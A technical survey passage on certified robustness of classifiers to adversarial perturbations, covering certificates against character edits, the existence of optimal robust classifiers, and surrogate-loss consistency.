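They accept that a certificate is useful when the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance. With additive noise, the received input then has the same label as the original. But most of the rotation certificates described here apply only to a known, upright original. If a picture may already be tilted, only an individual guarantee of the kind Fischer and colleagues studied connects the predicted label to the original's label, and that guarantee still assumes a limit on the attacker's angle.

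## Certificates for character edits

A rotation certificate usually applies only to a known original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that character edits don't have this problem because edit distance, like the length of additive noise, is symmetric. A certificate of radius $r$ for the text a system receives therefore also covers the original if the attacker made at most $r$ edits. If the attacker can only insert characters, the defender needs a certificate against deletions, since deleting the inserted characters restores the original.

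Several edits allow far too many texts to test one by one, so a proof has to cover them together.

### Enclosing the substitutions

A neural network first turns each character into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang, Stanforth and colleagues enclose the embeddings of all the altered texts in a simple shape, then bound what the network can output for any point in that shape.

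*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) uses the text "ab" as an example. An attacker may change "a" to "z" or "b" to "g". Suppose that each embedding is a single number, with a = 0, z = 1, b = 2 and g = 3. Then "ab" is the point (0, 2), and one substitution gives "zb" at (1, 2) or "ag" at (0, 3). The smallest box around these three points also contains (1, 3), the point for "zg", which takes two substitutions, and (0.5, 2.5), which no string produces.

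These extra points can prevent certification. Suppose the classifier's score is 3.5 minus the sum of the two numbers, and a positive score gives the correct label. The original text scores 1.5 and both altered texts score 0.5, so no single substitution changes the label. But the box's corner at (1, 3) scores −0.5, so the box can't be used to certify this. For a long text, the box includes points where every character changes at once.

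Huang, Stanforth and colleagues therefore use a simplex, here the triangle whose corners are the three texts. It still contains (0.5, 2.5) but excludes "zg". A linear score is lowest at a corner, so the bound is 0.5 and the certificate succeeds. For $\delta$ substitutions, they stretch the simplex away from the original by a factor of $\delta$. With $\delta = 2$, the far corners move to (2, 2) and (0, 4), and "zg" lies halfway between them. The stretched simplex is still too large in general, because it includes the result of applying the most damaging edit $\delta$ times, which the attacker cannot do.

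The bounds for the network's first layer come from running every corner through it and recording each unit's lowest and highest values. Interval bound propagation then carries these ranges through the later layers. The lower end of a weighted sum is calculated from the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. For a certificate, as in DeepG, the correct label's lowest possible score must exceed every other label's highest.

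Intervals ignore relationships between the values of different units. If two units vary between 0 and 1 but always equal each other, their difference is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −1 to 1. The bounds were very loose for ordinarily trained networks, so Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained networks to do well on the worst scores that the intervals allow.

The table shows accuracy for sentences from film reviews with up to three substitutions and for AG's News stories with up to two. Each substitution replaced a character with one from a neighbouring key. "All texts" means a prediction counts only if it is correct for every allowed text, and one review can have 1.4 million of them.

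| Training | Reviews, unaltered | Reviews, HotFlip | Reviews, all texts | News, unaltered | News, HotFlip | News, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| On interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Adversarial training seemed to protect the review classifier against HotFlip, the gradient attack used in that training, but testing every perturbed version of each review revealed errors on most of them. Training on interval bounds lowered accuracy on unperturbed reviews by 5.6 points and made nearly all of the remaining correct predictions robust.

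The restriction to neighbouring keys helps a great deal. It leaves at most 206 texts at distance one for a review.

Zhang and colleagues extend the enclosure to any edit that preserves length, such as swapping two neighbouring letters. Insertions and deletions change the number of embeddings, so the enclosure can't cover them. Training instead searches for a damaging insertion or deletion and encloses only the substitutions around it. For film reviews with up to one insertion and one substitution, both using neighbouring keys, this raised accuracy over all allowed texts from 24.4% to 55.2%, compared with 33.4% for adversarial training with HotFlip. They measured these accuracies by checking every allowed text, so the method makes networks more robust but gives no fast certificate against insertions.

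### Votes over incomplete texts

Randomized smoothing works for text if the defender hides characters instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose the defender makes many copies of a text, hides each character in each copy independently with probability $p$, and takes a vote over the copies. An attacker substitutes $k$ characters in the text.

Compare a copy of the original with a copy of the altered text that hides the same positions. If both hide all $k$ edited positions, the copies are identical and get the same label. This happens with probability $p^k$. The vote can change only in copies that keep at least one edited position, so a label with an original share of $\mu$ keeps a share of at least

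$$\mu - (1-p^k).$$

The prediction is safe if this lower bound exceeds one half. For $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.95$, the bound is 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54 after five substitutions and 0.48 after six, so the certified radius is five.

Even when the vote is unanimous, certifying a radius of $k$ characters requires $p^k > 0.5$, where $p$ is the probability of hiding each character. This limits the radius to 6 for $p = 0.9$ and 68 for $p = 0.99$. Hiding more characters raises the limit but gives the classifier less text to work with. Of 100 characters, about ten remain visible at $p = 0.9$ and about one at $p = 0.99$.

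*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes characters instead of masking them, which extends the argument to edits that change a text's length. The longest common subsequence of "stone" and "tones", meaning the longest string that can be made from either word by deleting characters, is "tone". Copies of "stone" that lose the "s" have the same distribution as copies of "tones" that lose the final "s", so the two votes can differ by at most $1-p$, the same bound as for one substitution.

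The same comparison gives a separate bound for each type of edit. The leading label keeps a share of at least $p^k\mu$ after $k$ insertions and at least $1-(1-\mu)/p^k$ after $k$ deletions. With $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.95$, the certificate covers six insertions or 21 deletions. Substitutions are the worst case, so the radius for any mixture of edits is still five.

RS-Del was built for malware detection, where the text is a program file and the characters are bytes. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, it classified 96.5% of files correctly, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. For 91% of files, the prediction was correct and certified against 128 byte edits. Such high deletion rates suit only very long inputs, because a text of 100 characters would keep half a character on average.

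### More labels and ordinary text

The rule above requires the leading label to keep more than half of the votes. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, also use the runner-up's share $\mu'$. Edits can shrink the gap between the two by at most $2(1-p^k)$, so the prediction is safe if

$$p^k > \frac{2+\mu'-\mu}{2}.$$

If the leading label has 55% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, this gives a radius of two at $p = 0.9$, while the majority rule gives zero.

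They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on texts with random deletions. In their experiments, they deleted whole words and counted edits in words. The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and the median certified radius.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, 90% deleted | Radius, 90% deleted | Accuracy, 99% deleted | Radius, 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
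| AG's News | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 | 25.1% | 0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 68.0% | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 84.2% | 25 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 86.9% | 19 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 | 85.8% | 16 |

For spam and unreliable news, the median radius of six is the largest possible at 90% deletion, so the limit there comes from the deletion rate rather than the classifier's confidence. Film reviews have smaller radii than other texts of similar length, probably because a single word can decide the sentiment.

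These word-edit radii also give guarantees for character edits. Any number of typos inside one word count as one word edit. Adding a space counts as two, since splitting "excellent" into "excel lent" replaces one word and inserts another. A radius of six word edits therefore covers any three character edits, or any number of typos within six words if the spaces stay in place.

Each certificate used 5,000 runs of the network and took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds. An earlier method that masks words took longer, 4.0 to 17.8 seconds, because masked copies keep their full length. That method also covers only substitutions.

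A single deletion rate suits some texts better than others. A rate of 90% leaves about four words of an average AG's News story but 38 of a satirical article. *AdaptDel* (2025) addresses this by adapting the deletion rate to the input.

### A radius from one run

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify robustness without voting by limiting how much one edit can change a network's output. Let $g$ be the margin, the predicted label's score minus a rival label's. If one edit changes $g$ by at most $G$ (a Lipschitz constant of $g$), then $k$ edits change it by at most $kG$, so the rival's score cannot exceed the predicted label's while $k < g/G$.

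In a simple example, every letter has a value between −0.5 and 0.5, and the margin is the sum of these values over the text. Inserting or deleting a letter changes the sum by at most 0.5, and substituting one changes it by at most 1. A text with a margin of 2.4 therefore keeps its label after any two edits.

Their method, LipsLev, applies this idea to convolutional networks, whose layers combine neighbouring characters. Inside the network, a text is a sequence of vectors. Ordinary edit distance doesn't apply to these sequences, so LipsLev uses the ERP distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

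Each part of the network can increase this distance only by a known factor. One edit changes the sequence of embeddings by at most $M$, which is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. A convolutional layer that applies matrices $K_1,\dots,K_q$ to $q$ neighbouring positions multiplies the distance by at most the sum of their norms. ReLU and the final sum over all positions do not increase it. For a network with one such layer,

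$$G = \|w_y-w_{y'}\|_2\;\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{q}\|K_i\|_2\Big)\;M,$$

where $w_y$ and $w_{y'}$ are the output weights of the two labels. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, during training as well as afterwards, so $G$ is at most 1. One run of the network then gives both the label and a certified radius, with no sampling error.

This restriction reduces accuracy. On film-review sentences from SST-2, an ordinary version of the network reached 87% accuracy, but its constant of about 129 was too large to certify any prediction. The restricted version reached 67%, and its predictions were both correct and certified against one character edit for 7% of the sentences. Adding layers lowered both figures.

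### The methods compared

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher compared several methods on the same networks. They allowed insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, using every character in the dataset except capitals. This gives up to 33,742 texts at distance one for SST-2 and 85,686 for AG's News. For each dataset, the table uses the version of the network with the best LipsLev result at one edit. Every column except the first shows the share of texts whose prediction is both correct and certified.

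| Texts | Accuracy | Test every text, 1 edit | Intervals, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | RS-Del, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits | RS-Del, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% | 0.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 21.1% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 0.9% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 66.0% | 75.3% | 54.0% |

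For a story from AG's News, LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds, RS-Del 1.7, and the interval method and exhaustive testing about 30. The interval method was slower than exhaustive testing because it also has to run every edited text through the first layer. It is therefore pointless here at one edit, since exhaustive testing gives the exact answer sooner. LipsLev is useful when speed matters or the attacker can make more edits. On Fake-News, a collection of long articles, LipsLev certified about 24% of texts at five edits and 4% at ten.

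RS-Del is at a disadvantage in this table because it ran on networks built for LipsLev. On IMDB, its accuracy on unaltered reviews was only 6.9%. RS-Del works best with a network trained on texts with deletions, as in CERT-ED. At 90% deletion, CERT-ED classified 91.7% of AG's News stories correctly, and at least half of the stories had a radius of three words or more. So at least 42% of stories were classified correctly with a certificate for any single character edit, slightly more than LipsLev's 39%. CERT-ED also had much higher accuracy on unaltered text, but it needed thousands of runs of a larger network and allowed a 5% chance of error per certificate.

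These radii are close to, but mostly below, the number of edits that strong attacks need. Against an unprotected BERT, Charmer needed an average of 3.7 character edits for AG's News and 1.5 for film-review sentences. On the LipsLev network for AG's News, Charmer's two-edit attack left 46.5% of predictions correct, while LipsLev certified only 13.9%, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures. At one edit, Charmer came within 0.2 points of the exact result, so most of the gap at two edits probably comes from LipsLev's loose bound.

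A larger radius is not always desirable. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a one-word certificate for the first sentence must give all three the same label. A radius of a few edits also does not help against an attacker who inserts hundreds of invisible characters. Removing those characters before classification would be more useful.

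### Language models as classifiers

LipsLev does not extend easily to large language models. Editing one character can change several tokens, and the attention layers in these models have no finite Lipschitz constant. Smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the model's outputs.

Smoothing can work with far fewer runs than usual, as Seferis and colleagues argue for images. At 90% deletion, 100 unanimous votes certify five edits with at most a 0.1% chance of error, and unlimited votes would certify only six. Getting a unanimous vote is harder, because a model without special training may not understand a text that has lost most of its characters.

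*CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models that classify text, but its radius counts only substituted words. Inserting one word near the start shifts all the later ones, so such a certificate does not cover that edit.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models as detectors of harmful requests. With a smoothing method that randomly replaces tokens, a GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 substitutions. This is fairly close to a human estimate of how many substitutions a request can undergo before its meaning changes.

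## Whether an optimal robust classifier exists

A certificate describes one classifier, but adversarial risk also has a lower limit across all possible classifiers. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) treats this limit as a benchmark, because no trained network can beat it against the same attacker. A classifier that attains the limit for a given data distribution is called an adversarial Bayes classifier, but it is not obvious that one exists.

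### Why an attacker makes the choice harder

Suppose there are two labels, +1 and −1, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has label +1. Without an attacker, the best classifier outputs +1 wherever $\eta(x)$ exceeds one half.

Now let $A$ be the set of inputs that a classifier labels +1, $A^c$ the set of all others, and $A^\varepsilon$ the set of inputs that an attacker can move into $A$. The adversarial risk is

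$$R^\varepsilon(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\eta(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in A^\varepsilon\} + \eta(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in (A^c)^\varepsilon\}\big].$$

Each label now affects the loss at other inputs, so the labels cannot be chosen separately. There may also be no lowest loss, just as $1/x^2$ has no lowest value because it gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never equals 0. A sequence of better and better classifiers might not converge to any classifier.

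In simple cases, one can compute the optimal robust classifier. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, both labels are equally common, and inputs labelled −1 and +1 follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1. Without an attacker, the best classifier has its threshold at 1 and an error of 15.9%. If the attacker can shift each input by up to 0.5, the same threshold is still optimal, but the risk is 30.9%. At a shift of 1, the risk reaches 50%, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

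Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives a condition for the thresholds of well-behaved optimal classifiers in one dimension. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the densities of the two classes. Without an attacker, they are equal at each threshold. With one, the left end $a$ of an interval labelled +1 satisfies

$$p_1(a+\varepsilon) = p_0(a-\varepsilon).$$

An optimal robust classifier trivially exists when inputs are stored in a computer and have a fixed size. For example, there are finitely many 224 by 224 images with 256 levels per colour value, so there are finitely many ways to label them, and for any given attacker at least one of these has the lowest risk. Existence is not obvious when inputs are vectors of real numbers, as most theorems about training assume, or texts of any length.

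### The theorem for additive perturbations

Awasthi and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists when the attacker can add any vector of length at most $\varepsilon$, measured in any norm. The theorem assumes that at least one of the two classes has a density, meaning that that class gives probability zero to every set of zero volume. The original 2021 version did not include this assumption, covered fewer norms and contained two errors in its theorem statements, which the extended version corrects.

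The proof starts with classifiers $A_1, A_2, \dots$ whose risks approach the lowest value. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that infinitely many of them label +1. Awasthi and colleagues show that, for a suitable subsequence, $A$ attains the lowest value. They use Fatou's lemma, which says that the limit of a sequence of averages cannot be smaller than the average of the lower limits. (The lower limit of a sequence of zeros and ones is 1 only if the sequence is 1 from some point on.) This gives

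$$\inf R^\varepsilon \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\eta)\liminf_n \mathbf{1}_{A_n^\varepsilon} + \eta\,\liminf_n \mathbf{1}_{(A_n^c)^\varepsilon}\big].$$

It remains to show that the right-hand side is at least $R^\varepsilon(A)$. For the second term, if an attacker can move $x$ to a point outside $A$, then only finitely many of the classifiers label that point +1, so $x$ is in $(A_n^c)^\varepsilon$ for all large enough $n$.

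The first term is harder. If the attacker can move $x$ to a point in $A$, infinitely many classifiers label that point +1, but infinitely many others may label it −1. The lower limit could then be 0 even though $A$ makes an error at $x$. Awasthi and colleagues rule this out with a lemma. They prove that for some subsequence, except on a set of zero volume, any input that belongs to infinitely many of the sets $A_n^\varepsilon$ belongs to all of them from some point on. Only this term needs the lemma, so only one class needs a density.

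The lemma relies on the fact that enlarging a set by a ball smooths it, and it would be false for the sets $A_n$ themselves. Suppose that $A_n$ contains the numbers between 0 and 1 whose $n$-th binary digit is 1. These sets form ever finer stripes as $n$ grows, and every subsequence of their indicator functions converges only on a set of measure zero. But once the stripes are narrower than $\varepsilon$, every number in the interval is within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe, so $A_n^\varepsilon$ contains the whole interval.

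To prove the lemma in general, Awasthi and colleagues choose a subsequence that converges in a weaker sense, so that failures can occur only on the boundary of the limiting enlarged set. Each boundary point touches a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ inside that set, so the set's interior fills at least a fixed share of every sufficiently small ball around the point. By Lebesgue's differentiation theorem, if the boundary had positive volume, it would fill nearly all of the small balls around most of its points. This is impossible because the interior already fills a fixed share of them, so the boundary has zero volume.

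Theorem 1 also shows that, for some optimal classifier, every input labelled +1 lies in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ whose points are all labelled +1. Relabelling any other point labelled +1 as −1 does not increase the robust error, because an attacker who can reach such a point can also reach one that is already labelled −1. In one dimension, this removes every interval labelled +1 that is shorter than $2\varepsilon$.

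Later work removed the density assumption. In *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022), Frank and Niles-Weed study continuous losses instead of the error. They prove that the lowest risk a classifier can guarantee equals the highest risk an attacker can force by committing to an attack first. They see this as explaining why attacks transfer between models, since an attack chosen first does not depend on the classifier. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) applies the result to a loss that is never smaller than the error but has the same lowest value, so a score function that is optimal for this loss is also optimal for the error.

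Optimal robust classifiers can also stay close to the ordinary Bayes classifier. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, within any bounded region, the distance between the sets that the two classifiers label +1 is at most proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or to $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes classifier has a smooth enough boundary. The proof assumes, among other things, that one label becomes clearly more likely farther from the boundary. The attacker is again limited to a norm ball.

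### Other attackers, and texts

Theorem 10 of Awasthi and colleagues states what the proof needs from an attacker in general:

- The set $A^\varepsilon$ must have a well-defined probability.
- Enlarging a union of sets must give the union of the enlarged sets.
- Enlarging an intersection must give a set contained in the intersection of the enlarged sets.
- Some sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the lowest value must have a subsequence for which the sets $A_n^\varepsilon$ settle down, except on a set of probability zero.

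If $A^\varepsilon$ is the set of inputs that the attacker can move into $A$, the rules for unions and intersections hold for every attacker. The last condition is the difficult one, and sometimes the first is difficult too.

Awasthi and colleagues apply the theorem to an attacker who swaps letters at given positions, choosing from a finite set of swaps. They use the fact that all finite texts can be listed as $w_1, w_2, \dots$. Infinitely many of the classifiers $A_n$ must give $w_1$ the same label, so they keep only those. Infinitely many of the remaining classifiers agree on $w_2$, and they repeat the selection for each text. They then take the first classifier from the first list, the second from the second list, and so on. In the resulting sequence, the label of every text eventually stops changing.

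The argument does not depend on swaps. Let $A$ give each text the label that the diagonal sequence eventually settles on, and suppose the attacker can turn $x$ into a text $x'$ that $A$ labels wrongly. All but finitely many classifiers in the sequence give $x'$ the same wrong label, so they also fail at $x$. By Fatou's lemma, the risk of $A$ is therefore at most the infimum of the risk over all classifiers.

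This derivation requires only that the set of inputs be countable. It covers substitutions, insertions, deletions and look-alike characters, even if the attacker can make unlimited edits or cannot reverse them. It also works for any finite number of labels. But it gives no practical way to find the optimal classifier, because the proof requires infinitely many choices.

### Elementwise scaling

Awasthi and colleagues left open whether an optimal robust classifier exists for elementwise scaling with factors between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. For $0<\varepsilon<1$, its existence follows from their Theorem 1 in four steps, though they do not state this result.

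1. Divide the inputs into groups according to which values are positive, negative or zero. All factors are positive, so scaling never moves an input to another group. One can therefore minimize each group's contribution to the risk separately, and there are only $3^d$ groups.
2. In a group without zeros, replace each value $x_i$ with $y_i = \log|x_i|$. Scaling then adds a number between $\log(1-\varepsilon)$ and $\log(1+\varepsilon)$ to each $y_i$. The allowed changes form a cube, but its centre is not zero. Each coordinate of the centre is $c$, and half the cube's width is $r$, where

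$$c = \tfrac12\log(1-\varepsilon^2), \qquad r = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

3. Add $c$ to every coordinate of the data and leave the labels and the classifier alone. An attack on the original data with the off-centre cube reaches exactly the same points as an attack on the shifted data with an ℓ∞ ball of radius $r$. Theorem 1 covers the second attack. Its density assumption still holds, because neither the logarithm nor the shift can turn a set of zero volume into one of positive volume.
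4. The groups with zeros have no volume in $\mathbb{R}^d$, so the class that has a density has no inputs there. Giving all of these inputs the other label causes no errors.

Combining the solutions for the groups gives an optimal classifier for all inputs. The argument fails at $\varepsilon = 1$ because the attacker can then set values to zero and move inputs between groups.

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $c$ is about −0.005 and $r$ is about 0.100. The off-centre attack is equivalent to dimming every input by about half a percent and then letting the attacker scale it by any factor from about 0.905 to 1.106. Suppose the input is a single positive number whose logarithm follows the two normal distributions from the earlier example. The attack lowers the optimal threshold from $e$, about 2.718, to about 2.705 and raises the risk from 15.9% to 18.4%.

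The density assumption is unrealistic for images such as MNIST digits, whose backgrounds are exactly zero. The later existence theorem does not need a density. Applying it to the non-zero values in each group, and giving the all-zero input its more likely label, shows that an optimal two-label classifier exists for scaling for any data distribution.

An optimal robust classifier still exists when software caps input values at a maximum, provided one class has a density. A classifier that receives only capped values gives an input and its capped copy the same label. The limiting set in the proof of Theorem 1 inherits this property from the sets $A_n$.

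### Rotations of the pixel vector

Awasthi and colleagues also left open the case of small rotations of the whole input vector. Read literally, their definition lets the attacker reach every vector of the same length in three or more dimensions. It is then easy to show that an optimal robust classifier exists, since it can pick the more likely label for each length. Under the corrected definition, which limits every turning angle, the attacker can reach only a cap on the sphere through $x$.

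Such a cap has zero volume in $\mathbb{R}^d$, so the boundary argument fails. The lemma itself is false for rotations. Let $A_n$ contain the vectors whose length has 1 as its $n$-th binary digit. Rotations do not change lengths, so $A_n^\varepsilon$ equals $A_n$. Enlarging these sets therefore does not smooth them as it did the stripes, and no subsequence converges. Theorem 10 could still apply, but only if one found a better-behaved sequence whose risks approach the lowest value.

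García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, take another route, through optimal transport. This is the theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Their attacker replaces the data distribution $\mu$ with another distribution $\tilde\mu$ and pays for the change:

$$\min_f\,\max_{\tilde\mu}\;\big[R(f,\tilde\mu) - C(\mu,\tilde\mu)\big].$$

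$R(f,\tilde\mu)$ is the error of the classifier $f$ on the new distribution $\tilde\mu$. $C$ is the lowest total cost of changing the original distribution into $\tilde\mu$, where moving an input from $x$ to $x'$ has cost $c(x,x')$ and labels cannot change. For an attacker with a perturbation set, allowed moves have zero cost and all others have infinite cost. The classifiers are soft, meaning they give each label a probability.

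Theorem 2.5 of García Trillos and colleagues proves that this problem has an optimal soft classifier under a few conditions on the cost. For free and forbidden moves on $\mathbb{R}^d$, these amount to the following:

- Leaving an input unchanged is allowed.
- If a move is allowed, so is its reverse.
- A limit of allowed moves is allowed.
- From a bounded set of inputs, the attacker can reach only a bounded set.

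Small rotations of the pixel vector meet all four conditions. Reversing a rotation leaves the size of its angles unchanged, rotations preserve length, and if a sequence of rotations within the allowed angle converges, the resulting rotation is also within that angle. Small rotations of point clouds qualify for the same reasons. Scaling by factors between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ does not qualify, because some scalings cannot be reversed by a factor in that range. Rotating an image with interpolation also fails the reversibility condition.

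The theorem concerns an attacker who changes a distribution. Theorem 2.9 returns to the usual attacker, who picks the worst member of $S(x)$ for each $x$, but García Trillos and colleagues state it only for metric balls. A spherical cap is not a ball in any metric that agrees with the ordinary notion of closeness, because such balls have volume. The proof of Theorem 2.9, however, covers every cost that meets the conditions of Theorem 2.5, and when each move is either free or forbidden, this gives exactly the usual problem.

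The 2023 proof needs a repair in the step that builds the optimal classifier from a sequence of approximate ones. This step takes the upper limit of each label's probabilities separately, and these limits can add up to more than 1. For example, if the approximations alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the upper limits are (1, 1), which is not a classifier. The repair is to first average suitable groups of approximations, so that the related functions in the dual problem converge almost everywhere, and then take lower limits. These cannot add up to more than 1, and the rest of the argument still works.

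For two labels, an optimal soft classifier can be turned into an optimal ordinary one. García Trillos and colleagues choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and assign the label +1 where the soft classifier's probability of +1 is at least $t$. The average risk over all thresholds equals the risk of the soft classifier, so almost every threshold gives an optimal classifier. This step works for any perturbation sets, so with the repair, an optimal two-label classifier exists for small rotations.

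The case of three or more labels remains open, since the theorem yields only a soft classifier there, and a soft classifier can be strictly better than every ordinary one. Consider an equilateral triangle with side length $2\varepsilon$ and one equally likely input at each corner, each with its own label. An attacker who can move inputs by $\varepsilon$ can take any two of them to the midpoint between them. An ordinary classifier can give each midpoint only one label, so it can protect at most one of the three inputs, and its risk is at least 2/3. A soft classifier can give probability 1/2 to each of the two labels at each midpoint, which lowers the risk to 1/2. The example uses additive perturbations, so the difficulty is not specific to rotations.

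### What training converges to

Whether an optimal robust classifier exists matters for theorems about training. The error is 0 or 1, so it provides no useful gradient. Training instead minimizes a surrogate loss $\phi(y f(x))$, where $y$ is the true label and $f(x)$ is a score whose sign gives the predicted label. The loss falls as the score moves towards the correct side. A surrogate is consistent if driving its risk to the lowest possible value always drives the error to its lowest possible value too.

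Most common losses, such as the logistic loss, are convex, meaning their graphs never bend downwards. Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent for all distributions exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, but no convex loss is consistent for all distributions under additive perturbations. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) describes a counterexample in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The score is $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre, where it is $-1/n$.

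The same failure occurs with character substitutions. Suppose that the texts are "bat", "cat" and "rat", that each is equally likely to have either label, and that the attacker may change one letter. Let the score be $-1/n$ for "rat" and $1/n$ for every other text. The attacker can make the classifier mislabel any example by changing it to "rat" or to something else, so the adversarial risk is 100%. A classifier that gives all texts the same label has a risk of only 50%. Under attack, every example has the loss $\phi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\phi(0)$ as $n$ grows, and for a convex loss no classifier can have an average loss below $\phi(0)$ here. Training could come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk and still produce the worst possible classifier.

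A loss avoids this for every distribution exactly when

$$\inf_\alpha\,\tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big) < \phi(0),$$

according to a theorem that Frank cites from earlier work with Niles-Weed. No convex loss can meet this condition, because the average of its values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at 0. One loss that does meet it equals 1 for scores on the wrong side, falls in a straight line to 0 as the score rises to a chosen margin, and stays at 0 after that.

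Convex losses may still be consistent for a particular distribution. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) proves that, if the data have a density, a convex loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy", meaning that all optimal classifiers are equivalent. Two optimal classifiers $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent if every set that contains $A_1\cap A_2$ and lies within $A_1\cup A_2$ is also optimal.

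This definition ignores differences that have no effect. In one of Frank's examples, inputs labelled −1 have density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and inputs labelled +1 have density 3/5 between 1/4 and 1 on either side of zero. If the attacker can move inputs by 1/8, labelling everything +1 is optimal, with a risk of 10%. Labelling any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 as −1 is also optimal, because the attacker cannot move inputs whose true label is +1 into that interval and can still move practically all inputs whose true label is −1 out of it. The example therefore has infinitely many optimal classifiers, all of them equivalent.

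With the two normal distributions, by contrast, the optimal classifier is not unique once the attacker can shift inputs by 1 or more. Labelling everything +1 and labelling everything −1 are then both optimal, but most mixtures of the two are not. For smaller shifts the optimal classifier is unique, so a convex loss is safe. Two normal distributions with the same mean and different spreads give a unique optimal classifier at every attack size. Frank notes that it is still unknown in general when well-behaved distributions give a unique optimal classifier.

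Consistency alone does not say how quickly the error falls. For losses that are consistent for every distribution, Frank bounds the excess adversarial error by a constant times the excess surrogate risk:

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_* \;\leq\; \frac{R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}}{\phi(0)-\inf_\alpha\frac12(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha))}.$$

The starred terms are the lowest possible values. For the loss with a margin described above, the denominator is 1/2, so a classifier within 0.01 of the lowest surrogate risk is within two percentage points of the lowest adversarial risk. Many convex losses also have a linear bound if neither label's probability is close to 50% after an optimal attack. For other distributions on which a convex loss is consistent, Frank proves a bound that depends on the distribution.

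These theorems assume norm balls. If all input values are positive, taking logarithms and shifting the data extends the theorems to elementwise scaling. Uniqueness and the density assumption are then assessed in the new coordinates. Rotations have no such change of variables, so although an optimal classifier exists for them, there is not yet a matching theory of which losses lead training towards it.

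## Sample sizes and trade-offs between perturbation types

The theorems about optimal classifiers assume the data distribution is known. In practice, a learning method has only a finite number of labelled examples, and a classifier that withstands every attack on those examples may still fail on new ones.

### Learning with any perturbation set

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ inputs that classifiers in the class can label in all $2^k$ possible ways. For example, the rules that label a number +1 if it exceeds some threshold and −1 otherwise have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers +1 and the larger −1.

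Without an attacker, a learner can learn a class of classifiers from finitely many examples, whatever the data distribution, if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. It can do so by picking the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked whether this still holds for adversarial risk. Their results apply to any non-empty perturbation sets and require no group structure, symmetry or distance, so they cover scaling by factors between 0.9 and 1.1, rotations with interpolation, and character edits.

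Picking a classifier from the class can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. One counterexample uses $3m$ inputs with the true label +1 and perturbation sets that don't overlap. Each classifier labels everything +1, except for one point in each of $m$ perturbation sets. There is one classifier for each choice of $m$ inputs, and no two classifiers mislabel the same point.

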